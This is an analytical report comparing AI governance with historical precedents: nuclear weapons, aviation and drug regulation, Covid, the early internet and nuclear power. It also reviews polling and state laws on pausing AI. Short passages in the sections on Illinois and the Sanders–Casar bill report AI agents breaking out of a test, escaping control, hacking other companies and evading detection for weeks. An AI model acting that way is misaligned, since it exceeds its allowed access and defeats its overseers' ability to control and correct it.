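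Hatz describes a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord that uses the Manhattan Project as a warning against a plan favored by some people who worry about AI. They hope a leading project could keep its methods secret and do the safety work just before it builds something dangerous. Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. Ord expects rival AI teams to stay close behind the leader too, which would leave very little time for the postponed safety work.

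After the war, governments considered giving up national control of nuclear technology. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, from a group working for the US State Department, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The group thought inspectors alone wouldn't be enough, because a country could too easily hide a bomb programme behind a civilian one. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. It added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

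According to Hatz's sources, the failure had several causes, including the growing Cold War, secrecy, domestic politics and reluctance to give up sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in the American lead. If this was the cause, the warning applies fairly well to AI, because the United States leads in AI and China would have the same reason to reject a treaty that fixed countries in their current positions. At the Security Council, China's ambassador warned against major powers seeking "digital hegemony".

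The nuclear institutions that people now want to copy came years after the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most member countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. If superintelligence arrives in the next few years, institutions built on this schedule would come far too late.

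MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) reports that Altman, in a 2026 keynote in India, compared the oversight AI needs with the IAEA's role in nuclear power. The IAEA can do its job largely because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh and count. Several works in Hatz's review propose tracking advanced AI chips in the same way. The chips are also physical objects, and only a few companies can make them.

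But chips differ from uranium in ways that weaken the comparison. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better physics does little to reduce that amount. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given AI result by about a factor of three each year, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, 25 kilograms would shrink to about 100 grams in five years. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can also run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Makrehchi thinks treaties may be too slow because AI spreads much more easily than nuclear technology.

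Inspections may still be feasible, since training the most capable models still takes enormous data centres. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker which concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying past nuclear ones if governments develop the methods in advance. This is a good argument for early work on inspection technology specifically. An agreement that depends on counting chips will probably work better in its first few years than later, as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

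Some writers would borrow deterrence instead of inspection. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which no country would dare to race for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a similar arrangement, "mutually assured compute destruction", as part of a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Cold War deterrence worked, as far as it did, because each side could detect a missile launch and still strike back. With AI, each side would have to notice when a rival was getting close to superintelligence, but a breakthrough in algorithms might give no visible sign. A country that can't tell how close its rival is could attack too early or too late.

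Another difference is that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Governments agreed after 1945 that nuclear weapons were dangerous because they had seen what one did to a city. Hatz found that many researchers consider the lack of any such consensus about AI a major obstacle. Even with that consensus, leaders took radical proposals seriously only from 1944 to 1951, according to a study by Zaidi and Dafoe that Hatz also reviewed. Governments could have made better use of those years if they had drafted a workable agreement beforehand, though this is a single case and the claim can't be tested.

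Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison most useful as a warning about how few people make the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions. But she also quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to publicly releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. A regime designed to stop a few states from building a technology won't help much once anyone can download it.

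### Aircraft, cars and drugs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the best comparison for AI, for now, is with cars, planes and drugs, which are essential to the modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He would require companies to put their most capable models through tests and audits in four areas of risk, under an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The government could block or reverse a model's release.

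He limits the comparison with aircraft to the current stage of AI. He thinks later models might be more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons. In the same essay, he compares AI's importance for relations between states to that of nuclear weapons. These positions are compatible because he uses aircraft to think about product safety and nuclear weapons to think about military power.

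The comparison with aircraft could support early action in two ways. It could show that democracies do regulate dangerous products before disaster strikes, or that they would have been better off doing so. American history gives little support to the first:

| Law | What it did | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | Licensed makers of vaccines and similar products | A contaminated diphtheria treatment killed 13 children in St. Louis in 1901 |
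| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Licensed pilots and certified aircraft | More than 30 airmail pilots had died since 1918 |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it | A liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in 1937 |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Created the agency that became the FAA | Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people |
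| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Required evidence that a drug worked | Thalidomide, a sedative, had harmed about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe |
| National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 | Allowed federal safety standards for cars | About 47,000 people died on American roads in 1965 alone |

All six laws came after deaths or serious injuries, and cars had been in mass production for more than fifty years before the federal government could set safety standards for them. Aviation had the best timing, because its first rules came after the first deaths but before most people flew. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926. Part of the industry had asked for regulation because frightened customers were bad for business, so Amodei's request for it isn't as unusual as it may sound.

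The claim that rules are worth having in advance has much better historical support. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960, a 1938 law already required evidence of safety, and a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking for more. The company still had no approval when doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. There were 17 known cases in the United States. The law's safety requirement stopped a danger that its drafters hadn't foreseen.

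Whether a checkpoint would stop a dangerous AI model depends on how good the tests are. Before an airliner enters service, its wings have to withstand one and a half times the greatest load that the designers expect. Engineers know which forces act on a wing, and every aircraft of the type has the same wings. But an AI model can behave differently for each user, and people can attach tools to it that the testers never tried. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most of what an OpenAI proposal would need to work, such as measurement methods, thresholds and qualified assessors, doesn't exist yet. An AI version of the FAA would need these too.

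Aircraft tests have also improved through crashes. MIT researchers estimate that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in the decade ending in 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Investigators studied each wreck, and regulators changed the rules. This worked because even a terrible crash kills hundreds of people, not millions, and everyone else can learn from it. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were a catastrophe, there would be no such series of lessons. The comparison therefore fits today's models much better than it fits the ones that worry Amodei most.

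Deliberate misuse is a further problem for the comparison with aircraft. Certification makes an aircraft unlikely to fall apart, but it didn't stop the hijackers of 11 September 2001. Airlines responded by locking cockpit doors, and governments by tightening screening. Much of the danger from AI in biology and hacking comes from people who would use a working model to cause harm. Pre-release tests can measure how much a model would help them, but don't control who has access to it. A company can also easily reverse a release only if it runs the model on its own computers. Once people have copied the model around the world, a regulator can't recall it the way it can ground a fleet of aircraft.

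Amodei also complains about one of these regimes, drug approval. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European process, and he worries that AI will produce more good drugs than the agencies can handle. A testing agency for AI would have to work in weeks or months, since a model would be obsolete long before a seven-year review ended.

### A pandemic

In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared AI with the start of the Covid pandemic. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) recalled that in February 2020 a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, but three weeks later the whole world had changed. He thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. His evidence came mostly from his own job, where he could describe an app in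 plain English, leave for four hours and come back to finished work. He advised readers to practise using AI and build up savings, and said almost nothing about what governments should do.

The comparison is useful to advocates of early policy because an epidemic shows how expensive it can be to wait until a problem is obvious. If infections double every *d* days, a week's delay multiplies them by:

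$$2^{7/d}$$

In Britain in mid-March 2020, infections were doubling about every three days, so they grew about fivefold in a week. Britain's official Covid inquiry estimated in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That reduction is smaller than fivefold growth would suggest because people had already started to stay at home before the law required it. The inquiry's figure comes from a model, so it isn't exact.

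AI also grows exponentially by some measures, but with very different doubling times:

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in a week | Time to grow fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid infections in Britain, mid-March 2020 | About 3 days | Fivefold | 1 week |
| Length of tasks AI can do, by Kokotajlo's estimate | 4 months | 4% | 9 months |
| Length of tasks AI can do, by METR's long-run trend | 7 months | 2% | 16 months |

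A legislature that spends between nine and sixteen months on a bill therefore loses about as much ground, by this measure, as Britain lost in one week. Congress often takes longer, so the comparison supports the idea that ordinary legislative delay is harmful, but it gives no reason to panic over a particular week. If an intelligence explosion doubled AI's abilities every two weeks, however, they would grow by about 41% each week, and governments would face conditions close to those of 2020.

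The pandemic comparison assumes that harm grows with the quantity being measured. In an epidemic, deaths rise with infections because a fairly steady share of infected people die. The length of tasks that AI can do has no such fixed relation to harm. It might double several times with little effect outside software companies, and then one further improvement might let an amateur design a pathogen. Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* makes a related objection, that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules. This objection is strong for jobs, Shumer's main subject, but weak for criminals and hostile states, who don't need a purchasing department's approval to use AI.

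Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objected to Shumer's account of who had understood what in early 2020, recalling that people in the technology industry already knew that February how fast a virus could spread. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply also called *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could complete long tasks at record speed, but called Shumer's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Shumer also mixed two timetables, comparing AI with three weeks in 2020 while expecting the disruption to take two to five years.

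Governments in 2020 also had a remedy they understood. Keeping people apart slows a respiratory virus, and officials could order it within days and lift the order if they had been wrong. There is no equally well-understood emergency measure for superintelligence. Three weeks' warning would be enough to close schools, but not to invent a method for testing models and train inspectors. Since preparation takes longer for AI, it would have to start earlier relative to the danger. Vaccines and mask stockpiles also need early preparation, so that part of pandemic planning is a better model for AI policy than the lockdowns.

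People also remember 2020 partly because those who raised the alarm turned out to be right. The swine flu scare of 1976 felt similarly urgent, and officials who had learned from 1918 made the wrong decision by vaccinating people before the virus had spread. They could have manufactured the vaccine and held it until the virus spread.

### The internet and nuclear power

Opponents of early regulation often cite the American internet of the 1990s. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, has long urged Congress to treat AI as the Clinton administration treated online commerce. The administration said in a 1997 policy paper that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. American companies went on to dominate the industry.

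The most important law of that period came early. In 1995, when only about 14% of American adults were online, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users write. Thirty years later the protection is still largely in place, although the companies that benefit from it are now among the largest in the world. The internet is therefore an example of early policy that lasted, so it doesn't show what happens when a government waits.

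The same act also contained a much stricter rule, a ban on sending "indecent" material to children online. The government defended the ban partly by comparing the internet with broadcasting, where courts allow more restrictions. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison and struck down the ban in 1997. The hasty ban did little lasting damage because the court removed it within about a year and a half.

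Light regulation also probably doesn't explain the American success. The European Union gave websites similar, though weaker, protection in 2000 but didn't produce a Google or an Amazon. The United States had more venture capital, a large market with one main language and a long lead in computing, built partly with government research money. It also had strict rules for telephone companies, which from 1968 had to let customers attach other firms' equipment to their lines. Without such rules, a telephone company could have kept the first internet providers off its network.

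The most important difference is whether the harm can be repaired afterwards. The internet brought spam, fraud and lost privacy, but governments could deal with these harms after they appeared, even if they often didn't. If mistakes with AI are equally repairable, the internet is a fair guide, but it's a poor one for threats such as engineered pathogens. The choice of comparison may also decide lawsuits about existing AI. Maas notes that a chatbot might get some protection from Section 230 if courts treat it as a kind of search engine, but not if they treat it as the author of what it writes.

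Nuclear power is the usual example of the harm excessive caution can do. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called the failure to build more of it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and used it to argue against precaution about technology in general. The loss may well have been large. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mainly by replacing coal. By the same reasoning, building more reactors would have saved more lives. Delaying useful AI could likewise harm people who will never be identified, such as patients who die before a drug exists.

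Regulation only partly explains the missing reactors. American utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and interest rates had risen. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase in the cost of American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. France had safety rules too, but its state-owned utility kept repeating a few designs and built more than fifty reactors, most of them within about fifteen years of 1974.

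The timing of the American rules also did damage. Regulators kept changing the requirements while plants were under construction, especially after Three Mile Island, and builders had to redo finished work. A utility could have planned for strict rules if it had known them when it started. AI companies could end up in a similar position, because they spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres before they know what the law will require of the models. Nuclear power is thus a good argument against arbitrary or changing rules, but not an especially good one against early rules. Some researchers in Hatz's review even take nuclear safety as a model, because operators must show that their plant keeps the risk below a set level.

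A ban on superintelligence could also differ from the rules on nuclear power in what people would use instead. The main alternative to nuclear power was coal, which was deadlier. The alternative to superintelligence might be existing AI, which people could keep using to develop drugs. The benefits lost to a delay would depend on how much more a superintelligence could do, which is as uncertain as the danger.

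The two uses of the nuclear-weapons comparison have separate rows in the table, because they lead to opposite policies:

| Comparison | Feature relied on | Policy implied | Timing implied | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, as a case for control | Danger to the whole world, and a scarce physical ingredient | International inspections, limits on chips, or a ban | Before rivals catch up | Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and people can copy models |
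| Nuclear weapons, as a case for racing | Military advantage for whoever is first | A national programme like the Manhattan Project | Immediately | The Soviet Union caught up in four years, and Germany had never been close |
| Aircraft, cars and drugs | Useful products that can kill many people | Tests before release, with power to block it | Before wide use, though most such laws came after deaths | The tests are immature, and learning from accidents may be unaffordable |
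| Pandemic | Exponential growth | Preparation in advance, then emergency measures | Before the problem is obvious | AI's abilities double in months, not days, and harm may not grow with them |
| 1990s internet | A new industry whose harms were hard to foresee | Light rules and protection from liability | Restrict only after specific harms appear | Its main law was early, and its harms were mostly repairable |
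| Nuclear power | Benefits lost through excessive caution | Few rules, or stable ones | Wait, or settle the rules before companies build | Regulation explains only part of the decline |

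## Have near dates and historical comparisons changed public opinion or law?

Researchers told some Americans that AI would take jobs within a few years, and gave others a distant date or no date. The first group didn't want more policy than the others. Most Americans favour strict rules for AI anyway, and several states have passed some. Historical comparisons helped justify California's law, but forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive seem to have played little part.

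### What a nearer date does to opinion

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment on 2,440 American adults. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports the main results. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to teachers and nurses. The date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

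Nearer dates generally didn't increase worry about job loss, and they didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. If urgency persuaded people, the 2026 group should have been the most worried and the keenest on policy. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that read nothing, but they wanted the same policies.

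When the groups were analyzed separately, only the 2060 group worried significantly more about losing jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' tentative explanation that 2060 may have seemed more credible. Someone who thinks it absurd that AI could replace nurses within two years may dismiss the whole message. Menon and Zhang didn't test this explanation, and chance could also explain the result. A significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

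The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question had a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. A nearer date might therefore raise support for retraining by two or three points without the experiment detecting it.

The results may also be out of date. In March 2024 AI could not yet work alone for hours on a programming task, and most people had seen it do little more than chat. Two years later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans said AI would cut jobs, and a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. A forecast of 2030 would probably seem more believable now. But the people who were unmoved by the 2026 forecast were right, since unemployment is still low, and anyone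 who had campaigned on that date would now have trouble getting people to listen to the next forecast.

### Stories and frames

Political messages without dates have had somewhat more effect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a made-up politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

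The statements had less effect on which policies people wanted. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. This is fairly consistent with Menon and Zhang's result, since they also asked about particular policies. A warning can persuade people that somebody should act without helping them decide which policy to support.

Battiston and colleagues also gave people the chance to sign a real petition. About 43% said they would, but only around 3% did. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign. The researchers think this helps explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on AI, since raising the subject may not mobilise anyone.

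The way AI is described can affect support for it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues presented AI to some people as social progress and to others as a Pandora's box, whose harms nobody can undo once it is open. The first group was more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves, but they changed how much the wording affected support. The difference between the groups doesn't show whether the hopeful description increased support or the frightening one reduced it.

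Legislators matter more than the public for passing a law, and there is one experiment on them. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank in late 2021 to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some legislators got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others got expert information with fact sheets, and a control group got only basic facts about the think tank. The researchers then counted who clicked on the material, signed up for a webinar, or attended it.

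Schiff and Schiff report that the stories raised engagement by 30% over the control group, about as much as the expert information did. Legislators of both parties responded equally to economic and ethical messages, and those in states with no AI laws engaged the most. But clicking on a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill, and few legislators in 2021 had firm opinions on AI to change.

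None of these experiments tested the comparisons that advocates of early policy use, such as likening AI to electricity or the atomic bomb, so they don't show whether those comparisons change people's views on what the government should do. At most, we can say that vivid stories get attention and that historical comparisons are often vivid stories.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

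Some critics object to talk of superintelligence because it gets attention, which they think draws concern away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

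Headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms, which people still found more likely than catastrophe. One result in the second experiment suggested that reading about catastrophe might distract people from present harms. Those who had read about it rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

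So individuals can apparently worry about both present harms and extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. Legislatures are different, because a committee can't use the same time to work on two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

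### What Americans think of a pause or a ban

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

Support for stopping depends heavily on the question. In August 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% favoured "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". The same year, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. After Sanders and Casar announced their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence,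 Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters about it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans.

Each of these polls offered one proposal to accept or reject. When people can choose a milder option, most do. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four choices: 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

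The clearest demonstration comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. It offered a ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe, against two different alternatives:

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | A temporary pause until there are stronger regulations | 67% in favour, 16% against |
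| Common Dreams, 2026 | The Sanders–Casar pause and ban | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options on pace | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

Support for the same ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered. That 42-point difference is far larger than any effect of dates or stories in the experiments. Campaigners and opponents can both quote this survey honestly, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the alternative was.

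About two thirds of Americans supported a pause in both 2025 and 2026, although the questions differed. The 2025 polls came before this summer's incidents with AI agents and this autumn's forecasts of 2027, so neither can have created that support.

Politicians have mostly not followed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked possible presidential candidates about a pause. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on it but noted that she was leading a House bill to halt data centres. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on data centres in three states. Data centres seem to be easier to campaign on than superintelligence because they are located in voters' districts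 and involve electricity costs.

### From tobacco to California's SB 53

California is the best-documented case of historical comparisons entering an AI law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed in his veto message that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought the bill focused too much on the size of models and too little on how people used them.

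Newsom then asked three senior academics and policy experts for advice. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out that June and drew lessons from three industries:

- Engineers made early technical choices about the internet that persisted even after the risks became apparent, so a government should act while the design is still open.
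- Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on smoking. This left customers uninformed, weakened state policy and led to years of expensive lawsuits.
- Oil companies had documented the risks of climate change internally, which is a reason to have outsiders check what an industry claims about its own products.

They added shorter examples of rules that had worked well, including seat belt rules, building codes and pesticide regulations. They also made clear that they weren't accusing AI companies of sharing tobacco companies' motives.

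The tobacco comparison does reasonably well on the test of whether the shared feature caused the earlier outcome. Smokers remained ignorant of the harm partly because tobacco companies knew more about it than anyone else and could keep that knowledge secret. AI companies also know more about their models than outsiders do, which supports a duty to publish regardless of how capable the models turn out to be. The comparison doesn't help predict how powerful AI will become or when.

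Bommasani and colleagues didn't rely on a date either. They described AGI as an uncertain variable, with experts disagreeing about its definition, its timeline and whether anyone can build it at all. They did use short-range forecasts of particular dangers, such as OpenAI's statement of April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. They also argued that a government needn't wait for harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do.

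Three weeks after the report, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill called SB 53 to include many of the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Several of its findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word, including the one that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Another finding is that companies that study their own products come to know things the public doesn't, which is the lesson from tobacco and oil, though the finding names neither industry.

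The report's arguments certainly shaped the text of SB 53, but none of this shows that the comparisons changed anyone's vote. The legislature had passed a stricter bill before the report existed, so Governor Newsom was the one who needed persuading. SB 53 was also easier for him to sign because it dropped the liability and shutdown rules that companies had fought hardest. The report may have given him good reasons to accept such a law, or a respectable way to accept one he already wanted.

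### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act the same month the California report came out. The most visible influence on the act's final form was California's recent law, SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53 before signing it in December 2025, and she presented it as building on California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it takes effect in January 2027. The act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

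Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. That same month, the public learned that a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test. This news probably doesn't explain the law, because Illinois legislators normally finish their session at the end of May and so had probably voted already. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned in June 2025 that Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual outside audits.

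These state laws are a partial exception to the American habit of regulating cars, aircraft and drugs only after people have died. Legislators acted on expected harms, though mostly by asking for information. They didn't ban a product or require a licence for it.

Historical comparisons have had a more obvious influence in Washington, where they have mostly supported going faster. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The next month he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold American companies back in a race with rival countries. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)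 reports that he still opposes slowing down for fear that China will gain an advantage.

The Sanders–Casar bill relies more on actual incidents than the other proposals do. Its sponsors' case, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, begins with admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. It describes how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and went undetected for nearly two weeks. It then quotes the same companies' promises to stop if their models became unsafe. It makes only one historical comparison, a brief one to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and gives no date for superintelligence.

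The incidents can't be the whole explanation, since Axios calls Sanders's demand for a pause a renewed one. They gave him examples for a position he already held. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so it is too early to say that incidents have changed federal law where forecasts did not.

### Are the companies just arguing for their own benefit?

Much of the case for early policy comes from companies that are building the technology, and some critics accuse them of using that case to get favourable rules. Lucia Velasco put this mildly when she called OpenAI "the most interested party". Other critics in the same Fortune article charged that large, distant proposals help the company avoid binding regulation now. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made nearly the opposite accusation against Anthropic, that it was spreading fear to bring about regulation that would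 hurt start-ups.

The companies' actions on particular bills are better evidence than guesses about their motives. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state rules on AI. That fits the accusation that OpenAI prefers regulation that would take effect far in the future. But OpenAI has since asked Congress to require testing of the most capable models, which would bind the company fairly soon.

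Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has given $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. It also sponsored a Massachusetts poll, reported in GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026), in which 75% of voters supported a state bill with AI safety rules. A company that pays for a poll can choose the questions, so this poll deserves less weight than one without a sponsor that has a stake in AI regulation.

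The companies reply that the rules they support would apply mainly to themselves. Altman argued in 2023 that regulation should apply only above a threshold of ability and leave start-ups and open-source models alone. Dario Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that the law crushes small competitors, but a weaker one to the suspicion that a company benefits when the law requires what it already does, because its large rivals must then bear the same costs.

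The other accusation is that talk of superintelligence makes the product seem inevitable. In "The Politics of Superintelligence", an essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan argues that if everyone accepts that superintelligence is coming, the people building it start to look like the natural people to manage it, and the public stops asking whether anyone should build it. OpenAI's statement that the transition is "already underway" is open to this objection. A new pension system, for example, is a policy for living with superintelligence, and the list of proposals doesn't include the option of refusing it.

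If the aim is to make people feel they have no choice, it hasn't worked very well. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, about half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, but nearly two thirds wanted an immediate pause. O'Sullivan's point may apply better to officials, who hear from the companies more often than the public does.

A forecaster's motive also doesn't determine whether the forecast is true. Tobacco companies had a financial motive for denying that smoking caused cancer, but their denial was false because of what smoking does to the lungs. The motives in this debate also conflict. Exaggerating what AI can do may attract investors, while exaggerating its dangers invites regulation and lawsuits. Some people give the same warnings against their own interests. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused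 both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to superintelligence. Giving up a well-paid job makes him more likely to be sincere, but it doesn't make his dates more accurate.

Self-interest is a good reason to check a claim independently, but while anyone can look up whether a proof is valid, very few people can check a company's account of how much faster its researchers now work. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A near date might therefore persuade more people if it came from somebody else, but Menon and Zhang attributed their forecasts to experts and didn't test whether the source mattered.

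## If the date is uncertain, should governments act now or wait?

The choice between acting now and waiting depends on which mistake would be harder to correct and on how much a government would learn by waiting. Uncertainty about the date doesn't by itself favor either option.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the car in the early 1900s, when planning towns differently would still have been fairly cheap. The commission thought the most serious problem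 was dust from untarred roads.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised governments to choose policies they could easily correct and to keep looking for evidence that they had chosen the wrong ones.

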